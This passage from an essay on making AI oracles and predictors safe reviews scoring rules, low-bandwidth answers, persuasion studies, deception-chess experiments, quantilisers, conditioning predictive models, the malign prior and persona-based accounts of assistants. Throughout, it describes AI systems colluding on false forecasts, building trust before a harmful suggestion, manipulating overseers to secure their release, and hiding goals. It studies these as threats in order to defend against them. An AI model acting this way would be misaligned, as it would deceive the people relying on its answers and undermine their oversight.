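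If all the predictors collude, their combined score is zero whether they lie or tell the truth, so the competition neither rewards nor punishes collusion. It relies on one of them breaking the agreement to gain points. Two copies of a model might never do so if each expected the other to give the same answer, because both would then score zero whatever they said. The training program in Hudson's experiment avoided this by treating the copy's forecasts as fixed, but a model that reasoned about its copy after training might not treat them as fixed.

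Predictors that wanted the regulator to make the loan for some other reason could therefore agree on a false forecast without lowering their scores. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with a single expert who cares about the decision, and proposes paying the expert enough to offset any loss from an action the expert likes less. This requires the decision-maker to know how much the expert stands to lose. As Chen and colleagues note, Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, whereas the regulator wants the forecasts because her decision affects whether the bank survives.

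## Restricting what the system can say

A good scoring rule can remove an oracle's incentive to mislead people, but it may fail if predictors collude or have goals other than a high score. The regulator could also limit the answers the system can give. If it can answer only "yes" or "no", it has just two ways to influence her, whatever its goal.

The information in an answer is usually measured in bits. A choice among m possible answers carries at most log₂(m) bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit, a probability in whole percentage points about 6.7 bits, and an item from a list of 1,024 items 10 bits. Free text carries far more. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a 300-word reply, the system is choosing among 10³⁰⁰ replies, or about 1,000 bits.

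Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers that someone would have to check in advance. At a minute per answer, checking all 1,024 possible 10-bit answers takes about 17 hours, and checking every 20-bit answer takes about two years of nonstop work. The bit count must include everything the system controls, including when it replies. Ten yes-or-no answers convey ten bits, and a system that can choose to reply after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 64 can convey six more through the delay.

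An answer containing only a few bits of information can still do a lot of harm. The false forecast of zero that scored best for the first bank was one of only 101 possible answers, and a "yes" to "Should I close this bank today?" is a single bit. Restricting a system to a short list of answers helps only if people have judged what would happen if it gave each one.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle with a restricted set of answers a low-bandwidth oracle. They again assume that some possible message would lead people to release the system, but here they leave it off the list of permitted answers. They think a yes or no answer is highly unlikely to get the system released. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. But nobody knows that length, and it surely depends on the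 reader. A dangerous message could be as short as "close the largest bank", even though an argument for releasing an AI might take pages.

The list defines part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. In their example the list names m companies, and the oracle's reward is

(m − r)/(m − 1),

where r is the rank of the chosen company's shares over the following week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. A sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out from the list and the reward what its operators wanted to know.

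People read every answer, so the oracle can again affect the outcome it is scored on. Suppose the regulator lists 100 banks, asks which will lose the largest share of its deposits this week, and publishes the answer. The oracle scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. If the regulator published nothing, Bank A would have a 30% chance of losing the most and Bank B a 20% chance. If naming either bank adds 20 points to its chance, A is still the better answer, because it would be right 50% of the time and B 40%. But if B's depositors are easily frightened, and naming B raises its chance to 60%, the oracle does best by naming B.

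Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or questions that are "top answer preserving". This means that the best answer when the oracle stays silent is still the best when it speaks:

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)).

Here o is the oracle's actual output, ∅ is a blank answer, R(o′) is the reward that a permitted answer o′ would earn, and "arg max" picks out the answer with the highest expected reward. The question about deposits passes this test in the first case and fails it in the second. The condition ensures that the oracle names the bank it would have named if nobody were going to read its answer, but even in the first case, publishing that answer makes Bank A's position worse.

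As with the counterfactual oracle, the reward must be episodic. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over a series of answers that each look safe. Even a single episode may be long enough for the oracle to be rewarded for a harmful answer. A commenter under *Contest* imagines an oracle choosing among several courses of action, one of which would prevent the creation of a hostile AI. If that AI would take over and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different course, and people couldn't tell why from the short list of respectable options.

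### Two safe answers that are unsafe together

Running several oracles creates the same difficulty as running one oracle with a long-term reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that people trust only messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. People could then ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would stay within its limit, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations.

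For example, the regulator might ask one oracle to choose from 32 institutions and the other to choose from 32 measures. The answers "the country's largest bank" and "suspend all withdrawals" are each harmless alone, because neither specifies a particular action, but together they could start a panic.

The danger is greatest when the questioner can't score the first half of the answer until she has the second. Neither oracle's reward has been settled when she reads the whole message, so both could gain from a message that led to their release. If she can verify the first half without the second, she can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. This design therefore works best for questions that divide into steps she can check separately. For example, she could ask in which month a bank's hidden losses began and confirm the month from its books before asking which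 branch they came from.

### What the regulator gives up

Limiting how much the system can choose also limits how much it can tell the regulator. *Contest* concedes that people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. If the regulator's list contains a merger, a loan and closure, the oracle can't propose a fourth plan, explain why it prefers the merger, or warn her that the examiner misread the accounts. Adding "none of these" to the list would let it tell her that something was missing, but not what it was.

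Some open-ended questions can still be answered by choosing from a list. For example, a funder could have the oracle pick one of a million research projects, fund it alongside another picked at random, and reward the oracle if she judges a year later that its choice did better. Unlike the counterfactual version, this never requires her to ignore the oracle. Her judgement can be entirely subjective, so it can cover qualities that she recognises but couldn't define. However, this method has the same weakness as training on human approval, because the oracle does best by naming the project that will impress her after a year. A choice among a million projects also carries about 20 bits of information, and nobody could have examined that many options closely.

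### How persuasive open text can be

Whether the restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on what a capable system could do with free text. The informal gatekeeper games suggested that conversation alone can sometimes change a guard's mind, but there are now much larger experiments on ordinary persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, talked by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included world-championship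 debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group, and by 6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI whose messages were roughly as long as a debater's and took roughly as long to arrive.

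| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with limited length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. This is the most direct evidence available that limiting a system's output makes it less persuasive, although the experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The restricted AI was probably less persuasive because it made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

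Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. A regulator reading a long memo would therefore have reason to doubt that she could spot its errors.

But a 55-word limit is very loose for a low-bandwidth oracle. If each word is chosen from ten plausible ones, a message of that length carries about 180 bits. The AI that worked within the limit was still as persuasive as a trained debater.

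The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the professionals by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The changes in opinion also faded. When participants answered again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

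Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their results show what the models can do on instruction but are weak evidence of how an assistant behaves when someone asks it for advice. Paid volunteers discussing public policy may also be easier to persuade than an official guarding a dangerous system, who expects manipulation and has colleagues to consult. The AI's advantage may also depend on the format. *This House Debates AI* (2026) tested a language model in Oxford-style debates against human experts. Independent raters judged that the model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked it sixth of 21 debaters. They scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but no higher on convincingness or evidence. The fading of persuasive effects over time offers limited reassurance, because a message that secures a system's release has to work only once.

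### Chess advice from an adviser who may be lying

Opinion experiments don't show whether people can use good advice while resisting bad advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying this with chess, which programs already play far better than people. Each player would be randomly assigned either a friendly AI adviser, which would try to help them win, or a hostile one, which would recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. The player would know only the odds of getting each kind. Hostile advisers would be common enough that players would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

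The paper reports no games, but its design could also test output restrictions directly by letting an adviser name one move, name several, or add its reasons. Miller and colleagues would look for the point at which players stop listening as the chance that the adviser is friendly falls. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for oracles than one of 20%.

A smaller game in the paper shows why a record of good advice may prove little. A player opens two of many doors, and an adviser who knows what is behind them suggests one each time. With 32 doors, each suggestion carries only five bits. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A hostile adviser would never give away the great prize, so a player who wins it on the first turn can trust the second suggestion. That changes if one door hides a trap that works only when opened second and loses the player much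 more than the great prize is worth. A hostile adviser will then give up the great prize on the first turn so that the player trusts its second suggestion and opens the trap.

*Deception Chess* describes a similar experiment with human volunteers. A weak player had three stronger advisers, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose to a computer. He won, but afterwards thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the computer's play collapsed before he could exploit that trust. He once made up a danger to discourage the player from a strong-looking move, but later analysis showed that the danger was real. The player also rejected a sound sacrifice that the honest adviser suggested, because he suspected a trick.

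In the organiser's only other game, a beginner lost after following a deceptive adviser's suggestion while short of time. Two games between people of modest skill can't show how anyone would fare against a superhuman adviser. But the winner described a method that may help people use untrusted advice. He tried to judge the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

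### Answers that a program can check

Some answers are so easy to check that the adviser's motives hardly matter. Miller and colleagues describe a player who must find an input that maximizes a mathematical function. If the player can easily calculate the function's value for any suggested input, a hostile adviser can only waste a little time. If the player can check only roughly, a hostile adviser will look for bad suggestions that pass. A spot check that catches 90% of careless errors may catch none of the errors that someone selected to get past it.

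Suppose the regulator wants a schedule of loans between banks that leaves every bank above its minimum capital. Finding one might be very hard, but a short program could check it exactly by adding up the figures, so she wouldn't need to trust its source even if the schedule ran to thousands of bits. If 1,024 schedules pass the check, however, the system still has ten bits of choice among them, and it might choose one that makes a particular bank dangerously important. She could ask for the cheapest schedule that passes, with a proof that none is cheaper. The system could then choose only among equally cheap schedules.

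A formal proof has every step written out so that a program can check each one against fixed rules. The program could read the proof and show the regulator only whether it passed. She would receive one bit about her question, even if the proof ran to a million characters. The program reads the whole text, so it must have no bugs that a hostile proof could exploit. Somebody also has to state exactly what the system should prove. This is possible for the capital rule, but no formal statement captures whether a merger would be fair to the rival's shareholders.

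### Selecting less strongly

When no program can check a system's advice, people could let the system write freely but limit how hard it searches for a high score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for doing this, the quantiliser. The announcement gives an example of the problem: a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

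A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary answers, such as the memos that the regulator's staff might write. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q at 0.1, it chooses from the best-scoring tenth. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is the probability of answer a among ordinary answers, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, then

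Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each answer's probability times the harm it would do, so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm of an ordinary answer.

Suppose one staff memo in 10,000 contains a hidden flaw that would cost £100 million. The expected harm of an ordinary memo is then £10,000. With q at 0.01, the system picks at random from the top-scoring hundredth of memos, and the expected harm is at most £1 million, even if every flawed memo scores in that hundredth. A system that always returned the highest-scoring memo might return a flawed one every time, at a cost of £100 million each. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the flaw looks like.

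A quantiliser's selection can also be measured in bits. Picking from the top 1% of ordinary memos takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection. That is roughly the information in a forecast given as a whole percentage, even though the memo may be 300 words long. The RLHF penalty for straying from the original model sets no such fixed limit. When the penalty's strength β is 0.1, scoring one point above another reply raises a reply's odds relative to the other by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

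The guarantee covers only harm, and it may not be enough for ordinary answers to be fine on average. Suppose 99 out of 100 memos each have a hidden benefit of one point, and the other has a hidden harm of 99 points. The average is zero, but a quantiliser with q at 0.01 might always pick the harmful memo. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be unlimited, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and only straightforward imitation of the ordinary answers has one.

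Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately poor measures of the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations, achieved more of the real goal than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q at 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but quantilisers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks only approximated true quantilisers, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its benefits can be hard to obtain in practice.

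The bound becomes less useful as the regulator asks for more than her staff could produce. If only one ordinary memo in a billion contains a brilliant rescue plan, q has to be about a billionth before the quantiliser is likely to find one, and the bound then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. The method also needs a large supply of ordinary answers that are already safe. Her staff can't write a billion memos, so in practice they would have to come from a model trained to predict what people write.

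## Predicting text written by people and other AI systems

To predict memos accurately, a model has to predict what their authors would write. Suppose the regulator trains a model on her office's archive without knowing that the rival bank bribed an official who wrote one in twenty of the memos. A perfectly accurate predictor will write a corrupt memo about one time in twenty, and more often if the regulator prompts it with opening words that resemble his. The harmful intent comes from the official rather than the model, but an accurate imitation of his memo can do as much damage as the original.

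The remedies for steering don't help with this. A counterfactual oracle ignores the effects of its own answer, but it would still reproduce the memo. A proper scoring rule would penalise the predictor for leaving out corrupt memos, because the archive contains them.

Predicting text written by people or other AI systems requires some representation of what the characters in it want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that didn't represent his ambition, or what she doesn't know, would be bad at continuing that story.

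### Conditioning on a useful document

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask how people could safely use a language model that only predicts. They compare the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world. The model predicts what the camera would record, which is text that somebody publishes and the developers collect. A prompt works as an observation, and the model continues it with whatever would probably follow if that text had really appeared. This is called conditioning, as in conditional probability.

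An observation is also evidence about earlier events. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. So a user can describe a result and have the model fill in the work that led to it. The regulator could give the model the title page of a 2031 inquiry into "the plan that saved the bank", and the model would write the plan.

Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss research on AI safety. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what a real web page with that title would contain. When they put the name of a research group and "Technical Report" before the title, it wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. They point out that this doesn't show whether the model was making its best attempt.

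The regulator can condition only on what the camera could record. She can specify that an inquiry praised the plan but not that the plan was good, and a corrupt or mistaken inquiry might praise a bad plan. She also can't be sure that giving a document a future date makes the model predict a document from the future. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models at the time instead predicted present-day documents that claimed to come from the future. Training on text labelled with its true date and web address might correct this.

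### Who could have written it?

The better the document a user asks a predictive model for, the fewer people could have written it. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with research. Asking for brilliant work would then, in effect, mean asking the model to predict an AI, and that AI might be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend.

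Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen:

P(author | quality) = P(author) × P(quality | author) / P(quality).

In a hypothetical example, the model estimates that people write 989 of every 1,000 rescue plans, safe AIs write 10 and a misaligned AI writes 1. Both kinds of AI are equally good at writing plans.

| Plan requested | Chance a person's plan is this good | Chance an AI's plan is this good | Human author | Safe AI | Misaligned AI |
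|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% | 90% | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Excellent | 1% | 80% | 52.9% | 42.8% | 4.3% |
| Better than any yet published | 0.001% | 50% | 0.2% | 90.7% | 9.1% |

The predictor is the same in every row, but asking for the best plan instead of a competent one makes it about fifty times as likely that the author is a misaligned AI. The risk levels off at one in eleven because one in eleven of the AIs is misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if powerful AIs are likely to be safe, predicting a world that contains them is fairly safe, but people also have less need for the method.

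The table may also underestimate the misaligned AI's share. A manipulative plan only has to look brilliant, so a misaligned AI might produce one every time, which would raise its share in the last row to 17%.

A model may imitate a superintelligent AI even if its training data contains no text by one. It only has to give some probability to such an AI existing, and an otherwise improbable document raises that probability. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. But the imitation could contain only manipulation that the predictor was capable of working out, so the danger should grow with the predictor's ability.

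A little evidence suggests that models sometimes guess that a text's author is an AI. GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer had produced it. When authorship came up at the start instead, the model named the author as "Sophia". But this is only an anecdote, and OpenAI had already trained the model to act as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

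### Keeping the predicted author human

One remedy is to describe a world without powerful AI. The prompt might include news reports that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, or that a nuclear war has stopped AI development but spared a group of researchers. But a superintelligent AI that already existed could fake these reports. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing and faking exactly these reports. Faked reports then account for about 1% of the cases that fit the prompt if the real disaster has a probability of 1 in 100, but about 99% if it has a probability of 1 in a million.

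Prompts therefore become dangerous when their probability falls below a certain level, though nobody knows what that level is. The calculation assumes that the AI would choose to fake these particular reports. If it would do so only one time in 1,000, the level is a thousand times lower. The same problem affects any attempt to use a prompt to create a counterfactual oracle. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a prompt stating that nobody read the predictor's answer describes an improbable world, which is more likely to have a hidden AI behind it.

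Developers could make a model less likely to predict AI-written text by training it only on text from before powerful AI was plausible. But a banking regulator's model would then know nothing about recent banking. If they instead trained it on everything and asked about an imaginary past, the model would have seen later text that contradicts the prompt, and might treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence of tampering.

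Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data so that the model might learn never to predict it. This fails if some AI-written text remains, because the rule "no AI text" then doesn't fit the data. A misaligned AI could also persuade a person to write text of its choosing.

Another option is to accept that the predicted author may be an AI, but make a safe one more likely by describing a world in which every laboratory builds AI by some reliable method. Whoever writes the prompt would need to know such a method, and anyone who knew one could use it directly. Without that knowledge, the prompt could still describe more careful testing and better cooperation between laboratories than really exist. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mainly as a backup in case a prompt meant to exclude AI authors fails.

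The regulator could also divide the work into pieces that a person could plausibly have done. She can't include one piece in the request for the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely to have been written by a person. If she makes separate requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a misaligned author, she should expect one such author per hundred requests. The risk doesn't accumulate this way if the model's predictions already reflect a definite answer to whether AIs of this kind are dangerous and only the regulator is unsure.

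Asking the model how to prompt it safely is a smaller, and so less suspicious, request than asking for the finished research, but she would need a reason to trust that answer too. Accepting only machine-checked proofs would help little because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, people can formally verify almost nothing they would want from a powerful AI.

The remaining option is to ask for less. The regulator could try a series of increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the plans no longer improved, since asking for more would then add risk without improving the plans. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit, even with every precaution, at what a group of highly capable people could do in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. Anything above that level would have to be written by an AI. They nevertheless judged in 2023 that careful conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level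 and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

### Messages written for the predictor

A misaligned author might also write with the predictor in mind. Suppose the regulator asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message she would send her present self a week from now if an erasure hid the oracle's answer. The message might list the banks that had failed by then. But if a hostile AI would take over her computer during that week, an accurate oracle will predict the AI's message instead. The oracle works out today what the AI would write, so nothing has to travel back in time, and the AI would choose its words knowing that an oracle may be predicting them.

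A hostile AI has little time to appear within a week, but a chain of forecasts can reach further ahead. Next week the regulator might consult the oracle again and copy its forecast of the following week's message into her own. If this happened every week, text written by a hostile AI ten years from now could be passed back through 520 forecasts to the present.

She can break the chain by not consulting any oracle for a week after each erasure, so that she has no later message to copy. Erasures are rare, so she would lose little by doing this. But other organisations would have to follow the same rule, or she might pass on forecasts from their oracles.

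The hostile AI's motive is also doubtful. It would exist in a world where the erasure happened and nobody read the oracle's answer, but its message would have an effect only in the world where people did read the answer. To have a reason to send the message, it would have to care about that other world, or follow a policy of making sacrifices in one world for gains in the other.

### Agents inside the predictor's hypotheses

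Paul Christiano has made a more abstract argument, in which the agents exist only inside a predictor's hypotheses. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could fully carry out. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It starts with a set of weights called the universal prior, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and predicts using the programs that fit the data so far.

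*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Some of these universes produce agents with goals, who gradually gain control of their surroundings. The program must also contain a rule for reading its output from some part of the universe. If the agents suspect that somebody elsewhere is using their universe to make predictions, they can try to control the part that is read. They would supply correct data for years, then give a false prediction that served their goals when an important decision depended on it.

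The agents need their program to outweigh the honest one, which simulates our universe and picks out the regulator's data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the honest program takes 400 bits and the agents' takes 380. The agents' program then has about a million (2²⁰) times the weight. Past data can't correct this, because both programs fit all of it.

The main dispute is whether agents could find the output. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic considers agents who know everything about the program running their universe except its 80 output instructions, each of which has three possible values. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁸, and the agents can only guess among them, however clever they are, because nothing they observe can narrow them down.

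Christiano replies that almost none of those possibilities would read the data from an ordinary camera either. Reading a camera would take a complicated extra rule, and he thinks such rules are more likely to pick out something an advanced civilisation could control. Such a civilisation could simultaneously build a quadrillion cameras, arrange matter in star-sized clumps and stage the most energetic events in its universe. He concedes that a camera on Earth has an advantage because it comes earlier in history, when there is less else to read, but he thinks this matters little.

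*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, that the agents would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it with less computing power than the predictor needs to use it. A reply in the same discussion is that such differences in computing power are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

One could also deny that this is an attack. If a sound method of reasoning gives a high probability to our living in somebody's simulation, perhaps we should believe it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a sceptic who held this view and has partly changed position. Solomonoff induction does not start out favouring the idea that a predictor is computing it. The people who built the predictor know that one is, so they may have good reason to reject a hypothesis that the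 method favours.

For real systems, the argument matters only if a trained network searches through very general explanations of its data. Hubinger and colleagues think a model might predict the output of a simulated camera if it treated the source of its data as an open question, but never would if it had a fixed idea of how people collected its training text. Better prompts couldn't prevent this, because a simulation could contain anything a prompt describes. Training doesn't reward a model for considering simulations, which is some reason to expect it won't. None of these discussions includes an example of a model that does.

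### Assistants as predicted characters

There is much more evidence that assistants resemble characters from their training text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, call their account the persona selection model. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

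This account explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than others to be malicious, so a model that learns to predict a character who does this should also predict more malice from that character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code openly, the code no longer implied malice, and training on it no longer made the models express a wish to harm people. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled this kind of change was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text.

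Training on descriptions of a character can also change how a model plays it, even without examples of the character's behaviour. After training on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, a model replied in German when told to act as Pangolin.

AI assistants draw partly on fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which were about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and gave the user a harmless reply. Nothing in Claude's later training seems likely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The opening words had already given the character a secret goal, so the test doesn't show that Claude had one, only that the model drew on fiction to supply a goal when the text called for one.

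An assistant can still behave much like a base model outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

Another test fits the account less well. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user gives, and the model has to continue the message with the result. The user flips the coin, so a pure predictor should favour neither result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the task that Claude prefers, while its base model stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the preference belongs only to the character or whether the predictor has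 acquired goals of its own.

### Training on stories about AI

If assistants take their character partly from text about AI, then stories about dangerous AI might help make them dangerous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

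They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
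|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for good behaviour. Adding stories about bad AIs removed that preference in the scenarios the stories covered and had no effect in others. Adding stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples did.

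Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. Stories about bad AIs did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices in some versions of the experiment that added them late in training. Marks and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such stories make the finished assistant worse, which is true of those versions but not of the main one.

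The experiment is evidence that a model's idea of what AI is like affects how it acts when told that it is an AI. It is weaker evidence that writing about AI risk is dangerous. The models were small, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a deception. The further training also left out several methods that the largest developers now use.

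A question-answerer like the regulator's assistant still has the problems of a predictor, because its memos are at least partly predictions of what a certain kind of adviser would write. Training on raters' approval influences which kind of adviser it predicts, but the raters see only the memos, so a corrupt adviser who writes well could please them as much as an honest one. One response, part of Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, is to train a predictor to distinguish what a document claims from what is true.

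A system that learned only from payment records and the dates of bank failures, and returned only a probability, would have far fewer authors to imitate. But most AI forecasters in 2026 are built on assistants, which learned to reason by predicting text written by people.

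## Whether a highly capable system would keep to answering

A forecasting model trained only on payment records would have few authors whose goals it could pick up by imitation, but it might still acquire goals of its own. Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a very capable oracle would need goals just to find good answers. If he is right, predictors and question-answerers are both agents, and the differences between them matter much less than they seem to.

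### Does finding answers require goals?

Yudkowsky argues that the goal of answering questions would give a superintelligent oracle further goals, such as getting information and finding better methods. He points out that even telling someone the time, which may not feel like pursuing a goal, depends on a highly developed brain, the skill of turning your head, which you learned as an infant, and a watch that you bought. An oracle would likewise have to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick the right answer out of a vast number of possible ones, and improve its own code.

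LessWrong's summary of the argument adds that more computing power would help an oracle answer accurately, so it might turn all the matter around it into computer hardware and kill everyone in the process. Yudkowsky's post doesn't go that far. He accepts that people could build an oracle, but thinks the hard part is making it do nothing except answer questions. For example, designers might give it an infinite penalty for any effect on the world except through its answers. But every calculation moves electrons, and even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. Every option would incur the penalty, so the rule wouldn't favour any of them.

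Yudkowsky is right that finding a correct answer takes optimisation. Suppose the regulator can approve or refuse each of 40 possible loans between banks, and only one combination meets all her rules. A program that finds that combination has picked it from about a trillion. But the program doesn't need a goal in the sense that should worry her. *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) distinguishes a system that solves a computational problem, as this program does, from one that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as a person does. A faster computer would help the program, but it doesn't consider getting one because it compares only combinations of loans.

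The same program can become dangerous if someone changes what it searches over. Suppose the regulator gives it a formula for how depositors react to every possible announcement and asks for the announcement that keeps the most money in the bank. The program then chooses a message for its effect on the people who read it.

Whether an oracle would need Yudkowsky's further goals depends on whether it has to get its own data and computers and improve itself. In most current systems, developers gather the data and buy the computers, and a training program improves the network. The network only turns inputs into outputs. This changes when a system does its own research. An AI forecaster that searches the web has to choose each query for what it is likely to reveal, and one that ran experiments would have to choose actions. *Tools versus agents* raises the possibility that nobody can produce a superintelligent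 tool without giving it goals at some point in its development. If so, developers would have to be sure they had removed those goals.

Seizing computers takes much more than looking for information. A forecaster would seize computers to improve its answers only if it represented itself as something that runs on computers, chose its outputs for their consequences, and had a goal that extra computers could help it achieve. One proposal is to build an oracle that has no knowledge of its own existence.

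### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, describes a system that learns to fill in missing parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. It would build a detailed model of the world in which it had no special place. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from news reports that an AI project used that computer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that project.

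Someone who wanted a cure for cancer would have a program search this model for the most likely way that somebody discovers one within ten years. The program would write the result to a disk and stop. The system couldn't deliberately manipulate its readers, because that requires predicting how they will respond to its output. It could describe to the regulator a plausible way for someone to rescue the bank without predicting what she would do after reading the description.

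Byrnes writes that the system could still cause harm by treating a crucial detail as irrelevant and leaving it out, such as the fact that the cure also starts a deadly plague. He would ask follow-up questions and expects the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative. He also suggests asking only about discoveries by people who have no AI oracle, so that the system doesn't have to predict its own answers.

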